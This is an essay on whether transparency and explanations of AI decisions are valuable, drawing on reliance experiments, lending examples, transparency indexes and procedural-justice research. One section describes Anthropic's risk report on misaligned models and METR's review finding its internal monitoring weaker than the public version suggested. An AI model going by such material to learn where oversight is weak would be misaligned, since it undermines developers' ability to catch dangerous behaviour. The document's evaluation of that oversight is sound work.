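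Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes. Checking an AI system's answer to a hard maze takes a lot of effort, but explanations that made the route easy to trace removed most of that effort and reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. By contrast, a heatmap of a hotel review leaves the reader about as unsure as before whether the review is fake. Many important decisions are more like judging the review than checking the maze. A loan officer, for example, cannot trace how an applicant's debts would lead to a missed payment two years later.

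Explanations may also keep people alert. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it when its accuracy dropped. This supports Buijsman's point that the best arrangement on the first day may not be the best one later. By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* found that explanations increased reliance. Perhaps people check explanations of puzzles because they can, but trust explanations that are harder to check.

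How much an explanation helps may depend on when people receive it and which answer it supports. Earlier studies found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a system that gave supporting explanations when a user's trust was low and arguments against its own answer when trust was high. This reduced mistakes about when to rely on the system by up to 38 per cent among doctors and laypeople. *Dissenting Explanations* likewise found that people relied less on wrong predictions when they also saw the case for the opposite answer, with no loss of overall accuracy.

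Simple warnings have done less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarises an experiment in which 400 participants, advised by an AI system, answered reasoning questions from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures. The experiment tested adding a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and implying an answer without stating it. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the system when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when they should have followed it.

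Experts do not reliably do better than beginners with AI explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and other people judged whether a tutor's feedback was effective, with help from an AI system that highlighted words or gave reasons in prose. The experienced tutors often overrode the system when it was right, so they gained less from it. The doctors who told Teach and Shortliffe that they wanted explanations might have had the same trouble using them.

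The largest statistical summary had a similar result. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. An average over such varied experiments can obscure cases where explanations work well, as they did for mazes, but the result suggests that a hospital or lender should not expect an improvement just because a system comes with explanations.

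There may also be better ways to combine two judgements than showing one party the other's reasons. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments, including several in which people received explanations, and found that combining independent judgements by people and AI improved accuracy. The Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used a similar approach.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

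The participants in these experiments were making decisions, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know whether a decision someone else made was a mistake. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a journalistic account of that year's research, reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods cannot answer this, for mathematical reasons. It also reports that the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most research meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so.

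Simple arithmetic is enough to see the problem. One popular kind of method starts from the average applicant's score and divides the difference between that score and the applicant's own among the facts about the applicant. Suppose the average score is 60 and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. The van applicant's debts take off 20 points, their income adds 8, and a short time at their present address takes off 3:

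60 − 20 + 8 − 3 = 45

The lender refuses the loan and sends these figures with its letter. Suppose that, judging by how similar borrowers have repaid, debts of this size should have lowered the score by only 10 points, not 20. The correct score would have been 55, and the lender should have approved the loan. But the applicant would receive the same figures whether or not the 20-point deduction was right, because the method calculates only what the model did with the applicant's data. Whether the model was right depends on facts about repayment that don't enter the calculation.

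An explanation of what would have changed the result has the same limitation. If the applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan had their debts been a third of their income, they know the model's threshold but not whether it is the right one.

Applicants can sometimes make up for this with what they already know, for instance that they have repaid a debt the lender counted. They could also object to a deduction for their surname without seeing any repayment records. But to show that 20 points was too many, an applicant needs to know how thousands of other people with similar debts have repaid, and only the lender has those records.

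CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract in Austria, had a different kind of clue, because what Dun & Bradstreet told her did not fit the refusal. She had that clue only because the firm's explanation was poor, and a false explanation that fitted the decision would have raised no suspicion.

To find mistakes in the model itself, someone has to compare its predictions with what happened. The European Union's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, partly addresses this. If automated processing was used to help assess whether an applicant could repay, the applicant can ask for an explanation and have a person review the assessment and the decision. The review could be more useful than the explanation, provided the reviewer has evidence the applicant lacks and doesn't just repeat the same figures.

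### When trust falls

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested how simply disclosing the use of AI affects trust. In thirteen experiments, people judged professors, managers, analysts, artists, investment funds and others, and consistently trusted those who said they had used AI in their work less than those who said nothing. Trust fell however the disclosure was worded, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. It fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Schilke and Reimann think the main reason is that people do not see using AI as a legitimate way to do such work.

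This is discouraging for companies that expect openness to win them trust, but it does not refute the instrumental view, which holds that trust should fall when disclosure reveals a problem. If a professor's use of AI makes grades less reliable, it is sensible for students to trust the grades less after hearing about it. It is hard to tell whether participants in the experiments responded sensibly, because measuring how much they trusted someone does not show how good that person's work was.

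The experiments do point to one clear mistake by readers, which is to assume that an analyst who does not mention AI has not used it. Suppose two analysts use the same AI program to write equally good reports, but only one says so. Readers will tend to trust that analyst less, even though he or she has been more honest.

This can also give people a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers' trust in an analyst is 7 out of 10 if she says nothing about AI, 6 if she admits using it, and 4 if she is caught hiding it. An analyst who cares only about trust then does better by hiding it unless the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. A duty to disclose would help readers only if most people obeyed it, since readers could then assume that an analyst who disclosed nothing hadn't used AI. If few obeyed, those who disclosed would lose trust and the rest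 would gain by comparison.

People seem to trust an AI system only slightly more when they are told or shown that it is much more accurate. In a 2019 experiment, Ming Yin and colleagues told some participants that a model was 95 per cent accurate and others that it was 60 per cent accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. Halfway through, participants saw how often the model had been right so far. After that, they agreed about 75 per cent of the time with a model that had been right 55 per cent of the time, and 85 to 90 per cent of the time with one that had always been right. These figures overstate how much advice participants accepted, because people often agree with a model when they have reached the same answer themselves.

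People's stated trust also does not reliably predict what they do, so *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews the two as separate measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). Their stated reliance accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

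The same study found that people who used the explanations reported relying on the system more, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. Evidence may make people more critical, or critical people may be more likely to look for evidence. In either case, a developer who wanted users to feel confident would have a reason to offer explanations and leave out the evidence. Surveys in which people report more trust after an explanation are therefore poor evidence that the explanation helped them.

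### What developers publish

The claim that transparency keeps AI developers accountable is harder to test, because researchers cannot randomly assign companies to be open or secretive. They can at least measure how much companies disclose. A Stanford research centre has done this since October 2023 with an index of 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses what it pays its data labellers. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the ten developers in the first edition scored an average of 37 out of 100.

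Six months later the average was 58, across fourteen developers. Much of the rise came from information that companies released because the researchers asked for it, covering an average of about 17 indicators per company. This is decent evidence that a public ranking can get companies to disclose more. But the improvement did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40. IBM scored 95, while the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI each scored 14.

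The drop from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates how much companies' habits changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the centre's own summary, notes that the researchers had added indicators and raised the standard for several others. Four of the thirteen companies were also new to the index, including the two at the bottom. In 2024 the companies had submitted reports about themselves. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists only seven that did so the next time, and the researchers had to compile reports on the other six, including Anthropic. The scores date from just before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, so they cannot show whether the law has helped.

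Wan and colleagues suggest that several of the leading developers scored in the middle because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, reputation is a weak form of accountability. It may discourage conspicuous secrecy, but it gives a company that already looks respectable little reason to publish more unflattering information.

The index also measures disclosure rather than its results, so in Heald's terms it tracks nominal rather than effective transparency. IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its models are safer than those of a company with half the score. An instrumentalist would want to know whether companies that disclose more go on to have fewer accidents or fix problems faster, which a count of published facts cannot show.

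### What inspectors see

A company's account of its own safety can be accurate and still leave out what matters most. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. The argument depends partly on monitoring what models do inside the company to catch dangerous behaviour.

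Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR using the unredacted report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

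A member of the public who trusted the published report would have reached the same verdict as METR, but partly for the wrong reason. The reason matters because it affects how long the verdict will hold. If the models are safe because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, whereas good monitoring might keep working for longer.

It was a fairly light inspection. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the employee-like access that a METR team received that autumn, so they depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, reviewers who know a company can block their work may write more cautiously, and readers cannot tell whether these reviewers did.

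METR found a subtler gap in what Anthropic had published about its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

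The public statement was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data than the October review, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Whether "not yet" meant "nearly" or "not for a long time" therefore mattered to anyone trying to judge how soon stronger precautions would be necessary.

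Inspection can also lead a company to correct what it publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and in May published both its original review and an updated one. The updated review accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinions. This is how correction is supposed to work, although Anthropic was correcting its account of the risk, which is easier to change than the way it develops models.

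These cases support giving inspectors access to what companies don't publish, but they do little to support letting inspection replace publication. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI observes that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly concern information that companies disclose only in private. It argues that private disclosure alone cannot produce the accountability that public transparency makes possible. When METR writes that Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it looks, readers learn of a problem, but without the examples they cannot judge whether METR has exaggerated or understated it.

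Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why the evidence should be published even if the inspectors are honest. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so inspectors have to make difficult scientific judgements, and other scientists should be able to examine the evidence and disagree. Publishing it would also make it easier to tell good inspectors from lenient ones, and harder for companies to get away with hiring the lenient ones. Sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, and an inspector's confidential report to one company doesn't help the others.

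Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, accepts that inspectors will never be able to publish everything. METR described its methods in that case but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can still interpret the incident about as well as she can. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November study of Anthropic's research are much less able to interpret its findings.

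## Whether people want explanations they cannot use

People keep asking for explanations, even though explanations often fail to improve decisions. But those who ask, like the doctors in Teach and Shortliffe's survey, may expect explanations to help, so the demand doesn't show that people value transparency in itself. A better test would give people a reason, or a hearing, that cannot change anything and see whether they still care about it. The best-known experiment of this kind concerned hearings.

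### Speaking too late

In a 1990 study, E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task with a goal set by an experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some could give it only afterwards, and the rest had no say. The students then rated how fair the process had been. Those who had spoken beforehand gave the highest ratings, followed by those who had spoken only afterwards, and then those who had not spoken.

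The middle group's responses suggest that students valued a say both as a way to get an easier goal and as a chance to be heard. If they had wanted only an easier goal, they should have valued speaking after the decision no more than silence. The timing should have made no difference if they had cared only about being heard. Some students who spoke late may still have felt that they had influenced the goal, but differences in perceived control accounted for only part of the effect.

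Later studies of voice, the psychologists' term for the chance to give one's view, have had mixed results. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting, found that voice made procedures seem fairer by giving people control, but could not confirm that expressing a view mattered apart from that control. In the two studies in *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), people assessed their own written work and were promised different degrees of influence over the evaluation. The more they appreciated the chance to speak, the fairer they thought the process. These results are less informative than those of the 1990 experiment, in which some people could give their views only when it was too late to affect the decision.

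But voice differs from explanation because it gives information to the decision-maker rather than to the person affected. A lender could listen to an applicant and then refuse without giving a reason, or explain its decision well to someone it never consulted. The 1990 result therefore gives more support to the third lender, who consulted the applicant, than to the first. Lind and his colleagues also varied how much students were told, and the students gave higher fairness ratings when they received relevant information about the task. That is closer to explanation, but the students could use the information because they were about to do the task.

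### Reasons without an appeal

When researchers ask people why they want explanations of automated decisions, most of the answers are practical. In the interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others wanted to improve their chances next time, or to expose discrimination. Some said they were the kind of person who needs explanations. Of these answers, only the last suggests that people value explanations for their own sake. Participants also said they would sometimes not want an explanation, such as when the reason is obvious or the moment is bad.

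*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, by Reuben Binns and colleagues, comes closer to a test because its participants judged imaginary refusals that nobody could appeal. In one online study, 325 people read about decisions such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. Each person saw either no explanation or one of four kinds throughout. The four kinds showed how much each fact had counted, what would have changed the result, a similar past customer, or statistics about people of the same age or sex. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair people thought the decisions were. But the reported tests seem to compare the four kinds only with one another, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

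The kind of explanation mattered more when people could compare several. Another 65 participants read about four lenders or insurers that had turned down the same person and explained their decisions differently. Participants tended to find a decision less fair when the explanation described a similar customer, especially compared with one that said what would have changed the result. In the laboratory interviews, too, people praised explanations that suggested what to do next. One participant, told that banks had frozen the accounts of 1.5 per cent of women, complained that this was "no information you can do anything with". Even when they were offered no appeal, these people judged explanations partly by how useful they were.

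Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather have judge them. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, whether applicants received a meaningful explanation, whether they could appeal, and in some other ways. Each system also wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.

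Offering an explanation raised a system's chance of being chosen by 12.8 percentage points, while cutting wrongful rejections by ten percentage points raised it by about 14. So people were, on average, willing to accept some additional errors in return for an explanation.

Applicants valued explanations about as much when errors were rare as when they were common. If they wanted explanations only to catch wrongful rejections, an explanation should be worth about three times as much when wrongful rejections are three times as common. The effect, which averages 12.8 points, would then rise by 13 points, from about 6 for the most accurate systems to 19 for the least accurate. It actually rose by 1 point, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 3.0. The value of an appeal barely changed either. Wang and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with people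 valuing procedure partly for its own sake, although the features for which they registered this hypothesis in advance did not include explanation.

The result counts against the simplest instrumental view, on which explanations are for catching errors, but it doesn't rule out other uses. A rejected applicant who learns that she lacked a certificate can get one before applying elsewhere, which is just as helpful if the rejection was correct. Some participants may also have assumed that a company that explains its decisions runs a better system than the stated error rate suggests. About half of the systems that offered explanations also offered an appeal. Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for explanations without an appeal, but someone could calculate it from their published data.

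They cite an earlier finding that points the other way. In 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that people valued being able to understand AI decisions at every level of accuracy tested, but rated it as less important when the system was more accurate. We would expect this if people value understanding partly as a safeguard against mistakes.

### An explanation after the decision

The economist Alex Chan designed a more direct test in *Value of AI Explanations* (2025). The plan was for 1,000 people to predict whether a particular borrower had repaid a loan. An AI system had labelled the borrower a high risk, and participants could bid real money for a one-line explanation of the main reason. Half would see the explanation before predicting. The others would see it only after their prediction was locked, when it could no longer affect their earnings, so their bids would reflect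 curiosity or some other wish to know.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the results, does not say how much this second group bid. It does report, surprisingly, that participants' bids fell by 25.6 per cent once the explanation became more useful to them. After their first bid, they learned that the borrower had spent the two years out of work on a training course, so they now knew to disregard the label if the employment gap was the reason for it. Bids rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the researchers walked people through the reasoning.

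This makes the hiring experiment harder to interpret. If people are bad at judging when an explanation would help them, the job seekers may have wanted explanations for practical reasons without realizing that those reasons become stronger as errors become more common. Their preference could therefore reflect a poor estimate of usefulness rather than a desire for something else.

People also avoided explanations in Chan's main experiment. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real loan of $10,000. About 80 per cent chose to see the AI system's risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see explanations. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were especially likely to avoid explanations that might involve race or gender. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that people who learned that the system penalised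 women or non-white borrowers were more likely to overrule it, which would have cost them money. These participants were protecting their bonuses, but a rejected borrower might well have wanted the same explanation.

### Paying for useless news

Psychologists have studied the wish for useless information more thoroughly with lotteries. In the experiment in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), participants could pay to learn early whether they had won, although knowing could not affect the result. They chose to find out in 44 per cent of trials, giving up an average of 2.87 per cent of their available winnings, but did so less often as the price rose. *When knowledge hurts* (2023) reports that people accepted even a high level of pain in nearly half of the trials to learn the outcome of a coin-flip lottery straight away.

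Participants in these experiments could not act on the news, so the experiments pass a version of the same-outcomes test that the studies of explanation do not. But the participants learned only whether they had won, while a rejected applicant already knows the outcome and lacks the reason for it. Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023), in *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, also question whether the tasks researchers use to study the wish for information measure a single trait. If they don't, a person who pays for early lottery results may have no interest in a lender's reasons.

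Applicants may even prefer not to know why they were refused. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that people seek or avoid information partly out of curiosity, and partly because they like to dwell on good news and ignore bad news. The reasons for a refusal are usually bad news, so an applicant would want to open the first lender's letter out of curiosity, but also want to throw it away to avoid unpleasant thoughts.

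### Habit, curiosity or respect

One possible explanation for why people want reasons they cannot use is habit. Explanations are often useful, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will be, so people may learn to ask for them without checking each time. The coin-flip experiment gives this some support. Participants wanted the result more when more money was at stake, although the information was useless whatever the stakes. In ordinary life, information about large sums usually is more useful. An instrumentalist can accept such a habit as sensible, like looking both ways before crossing an empty road.

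Curiosity would produce much the same behaviour as a habit of asking for explanations, and higher stakes could make a question more interesting as well as make its answer seem more useful. But the habit should weaken in people who have received hundreds of explanations and never been able to use one, whereas people who are curious about each new case would keep asking.

People may also want an explanation as a sign of respect. Lind and Tom Tyler have argued that people care about procedures because these show them where they stand with the group or authority in charge. In their review of research on fairness at work, Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) discuss this relational account alongside an instrumental one and a third, which holds that people care about fair treatment as a matter of morality. The wish for respect could still be instrumental, since someone who is respected today can expect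 better treatment tomorrow.

A reason leaked by a friend could satisfy curiosity but not the desire for respect, so comparing sources would help to tell the two apart. An experiment could give some rejected applicants the reason through a leak and others the same reason from the employer, with no chance for either group to appeal or reapply. If only those told by the employer felt better treated, curiosity could not be the whole explanation. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

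### Satisfied with nothing

People can also be content with uninformative explanations. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) cites earlier research in which even nonsensical explanations made people more willing to accept an algorithm's output.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tried this with information that was accurate but irrelevant. They built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, and it predicted that every black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most people pass, it was right 93.7 per cent of the time, although predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time. The 83 participants reviewed eight candidates each. One group saw little more than each candidate's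 profile and the prediction. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw the accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades, and profiles of similar candidates. None of the added information showed how the model worked.

The third group were the most satisfied with the explanation, giving it an average score of 34.2, compared with 26.4 in the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than the first group did, and followed it 89 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 75 per cent in the other groups. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least information noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

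This should worry instrumentalists because it means that people's requests are not a reliable guide to what helps them. A lender can satisfy its customers with charts, and satisfied customers will not press for anything better. Public demand that is meant to push companies towards useful explanations may push them towards attractive ones instead.

The finding may also weaken the case for the view that lenders owe people the truth about why they refused them. If people are equally happy with an explanation that contains no reasons, perhaps they want the experience of receiving one. The best reply is that these participants did not know the explanations were empty. A collector who is delighted with a forgery still wanted the original, and would be upset to learn the truth. To find out whether people want real reasons, researchers would have to tell them that an explanation is empty and see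 whether they still value it. The participants in Correll and colleagues' study were also judging other people's cases, and someone whose own career was at stake might have examined the explanations more closely.

### From wanting to worth

Even if better experiments showed that people want true explanations for their own sake, knowing they can do nothing with them, it would not follow that such explanations are worth having. Langton's miser wants money for its own sake, but that does not make money valuable in itself.

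*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the practical value of an explanation as the difference it makes to how well people decide. This is the average score of people's decisions when they have the explanation, minus the average score when they have everything except the explanation. By this measure, an explanation that arrives after the decision has no value, however much someone would pay for it. The measure is meant for explanations that help people make decisions, and it would be unfair to read it as a theory of what lenders owe applicants.

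Concluding that explanations are valuable because people want them requires another premise. The most familiar is that it is good for people to get what they want for its own sake. Many economists assume something like this, and philosophers who hold desire theories of well-being defend it, often adding that the desire must be one the person would keep if fully informed. On this premise, a useless explanation is good for an applicant who wants one but does nothing for an applicant who doesn't. The van applicant read both letters with indifference, so a desire theorist would say that the first lender did this applicant no more good than the second.

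In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill relied on a different premise, that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. Moore objected that "desirable" means "worth desiring", not "able to be desired", so it is unlike "visible", which means "able to be seen". Moore is right about the word, but Mill's point is more plausible as a claim about evidence. If people in very different circumstances still want something after they understand exactly what it is, that is some reason to think it is worth wanting. Hedonists can accept this and still insist that what people really want is the pleasure or relief of knowing.

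With either premise, it matters why people want explanations. People who want them out of habit might stop wanting them once they learned the explanations were useless. Curious people would still want them, but anyone who knew the explanation could satisfy their curiosity. People who want to be respected would also still want explanations, and their desire would support the constitutive view more than the view that explanations are good in themselves.

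Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that rational choice can make things valuable but merely wanting them cannot. On her view, we would have to ask whether the applicant has good reason to want an explanation. We cannot find that out with a survey, and anyone who thinks the applicant does have good reason will need an argument about dignity or legitimate power.

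## When transparency has costs, and where the views give different verdicts

Disagreement about why transparency is valuable matters when transparency has drawbacks. Without them, both sides could usually agree to have more of it. Ofri, in *The Curious Side Effects of Medical Transparency*, quotes the legal scholar Pozen, who thinks people confuse wanting transparency for its own sake with wanting it as a means to other goods. Ofri suggests that people who want it for its own sake might embrace it "whatever the costs", while others will ask what it achieves and whether something else would do as well. But people who value transparency for its own sake can still accept less of it when something else matters more, just as someone can value a friendship for its own sake and still miss the friend's wedding to look after a sick child. The views differ over how serious the drawbacks must be to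 justify secrecy, and over what the people who keep the secret must do afterwards.

### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

People who know how others will judge them have a reason to meet the published standard, even if they don't achieve what it was meant to measure. O'Neill (2002) describes the incentives that league tables gave British schools and hospitals in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC lectures. If one examination board sets easier papers than another, a school has a reason to switch to it even if the syllabus is worse. A hospital can shorten its waiting list faster by concentrating on certain procedures, even if other patients need treatment more.

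Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* gives the example of Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its history, the organization relied mainly on how much a charity spent on running itself. Low spending looked efficient, so charities competed to reduce it, and many ended up with too few staff to work effectively.

A lender that publishes its criteria takes a similar risk, but the harm depends on the criteria. An applicant who pays off a debt because the lender counts debts becomes more likely to repay a new loan. An applicant who moves the debt into a cousin's name for a month only looks more likely to repay, which makes the lender's predictions worse. A lender therefore has a better excuse for hiding the signs that are easy to fake than for hiding what helps people repay.

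Openness about one person's case can also expose someone else's. As Heald describes, British universities publish their rules for marking exams but process the marks anonymously, and no longer show students one another's results. A student who suspects her essay deserved a higher mark than a classmate's would have to see both essays to find out. CK, the woman refused a phone contract in Austria, had the same difficulty. The court's expert wanted her to see a list of other people's scores, but showing it to her could have reduced their privacy. A regulator could compare the scores for her, but then she would have to trust the regulator.

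Exposing a trade secret harms the firm first. If Dun & Bradstreet had given CK its formula, a competitor could have copied it. The public has less reason to care about this than the firm does, unless firms would stop developing better scoring methods because they could not keep them secret. The CJEU avoided much of the harm by requiring an intelligible explanation instead of the formula. Requiring reports less often can also help. Heald notes that Britain stopped requiring listed companies to publish financial reports every quarter after a review concluded that this encouraged short-term thinking.

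### Work that is hard to justify to outsiders

O'Neill also argues that openness can make people less honest. People who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth", and head teachers may write references so bland that nobody learns anything from them. She thinks that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency often does little to prevent deception. Nguyen agrees but adds the more serious worry that transparency can change what experts do as well as what they say about it.

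Nguyen starts from the fact that nobody is an expert in more than a few subjects. When the public asks experts to justify their actions, most of the audience cannot assess many of the real reasons. Some reasons take years of study to understand. Others are hard to put into words, such as an experienced paediatrician's reasons for judging at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention. Experts therefore face pressure to offer reasons that outsiders will accept, and this pressure distorts their work.

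One of Nguyen's cases is the US National Endowment for the Arts, which gives public money to artists. Members of Congress suspected it of favouritism and complained that plays it had funded did badly at the box office. Officials could have answered that a play was daring or original, but Congress had no way to tell an honest judgement from an excuse for giving money to friends.

Officials in this position might keep choosing plays for their merit and invent commercial reasons afterwards, which is the kind of deception that worried O'Neill. That becomes difficult when Congress can look up the ticket sales, so they might instead consider only plays that will sell reasonably well and pick the best of those. Eventually they might choose plays because they will sell. Nguyen cites research suggesting that something similar happened at American law schools. When a magazine began to rank the schools,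 administrators weighed their rank against their other aims, but within a decade most had made it their main goal.

A measure can even make success look like failure. The US State Department has rated other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A government that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer traffickers to convict, so it will appear to be doing badly.

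American lenders must give credit applicants specific reasons for a refusal, which can have a similar effect. An experienced loan officer may sense that something is wrong with an application without being able to say what. The officer can approve the loan, invent a reason for refusing it, or learn to ignore anything that is not on the checklist. If the officer's instincts are good, all three options do some harm. But the instinct may be prejudice, and the officer may be unable to tell. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and thinks it is most justified when the people under scrutiny are likely to be biased and those who scrutinise them are careful. Given how lenders treated women before the law changed, losing some good instincts seems acceptable in lending, though it would be harder to justify in surgery.

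O'Neill's remedy is "intelligent accountability", in which professionals answer to people who have the time and experience to judge their work. METR's work inside Anthropic is an example. Nguyen's discussion of universities shows the limits of this kind of accountability. One philosophy department can assess another's students, but this will not reassure a legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless. Inspectors from the field of AI safety will likewise do little to reassure someone who distrusts the whole field.

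An instrumentalist can accept O'Neill's remedy without regret if it catches the mistakes. It is less satisfactory to someone who thinks decision-makers owe reasons to the people they decide about, because experts explain themselves to other experts rather than to those people. On that view, the distortion of expert work may be worth accepting, at least when the decision is about a particular person.

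### A secret about encryption

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Publishing the details would have been dangerous. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and then announced the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

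The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but they urged a faster move to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They look for such weaknesses because finding them early gives defenders time to act.

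The case for keeping the methods secret is strong. Criminals who knew them could attack banks and hospitals that had not yet replaced their systems, while most people could do nothing with the mathematics. The case is less clear for the other facts. Publishing the names of the algorithms would show attackers where to look, but it would also help an organisation with few engineers decide which systems to replace first. The dates might reveal how quickly such models can find weaknesses, but they would also let the public check the companies' claim that they reported the problem promptly.

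*Silence at NIST, panic on X*, by the technologist Christopher Soghoian for Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that as of 7 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, had said very little. The most useful technical information had come from the National Security Agency (NSA), which much of the cryptography community regards as a malicious actor. An intelligence agency can benefit from a weakness that others haven't fixed. Nothing suggests that the NSA was trying to do this, since it was urging the owners of classified systems to replace their cryptography faster, but the public could not verify that.

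### Whether explainable models are less accurate

Requiring a model to be explainable may rule out the best way of reaching an answer, much as requiring an expert to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow might. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that lawmakers should face this drawback openly. They favour interpretable models where these are suitable. Such models are simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short series of yes-or-no questions. In some cases, including some in medicine, choosing an interpretable model means accepting lower accuracy.

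The usual way to avoid this sacrifice is to keep an opaque model and explain its decisions afterwards, for instance with a simpler model that imitates it. Babic and Cohen call these explanations "fool's gold" because they may not give the real reasons for a decision. They also point out that the same decision can have several such explanations, so a person who plans around one of them may be disappointed.

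Allowing only readable models may reduce accuracy, because the rule may exclude the best model and cannot add a better one to those developers could already choose. However, developers have to learn from a limited number of past cases. A complicated model may pick up accidents in those cases that will not happen again, and a simpler model can then do just as well or better on new ones.

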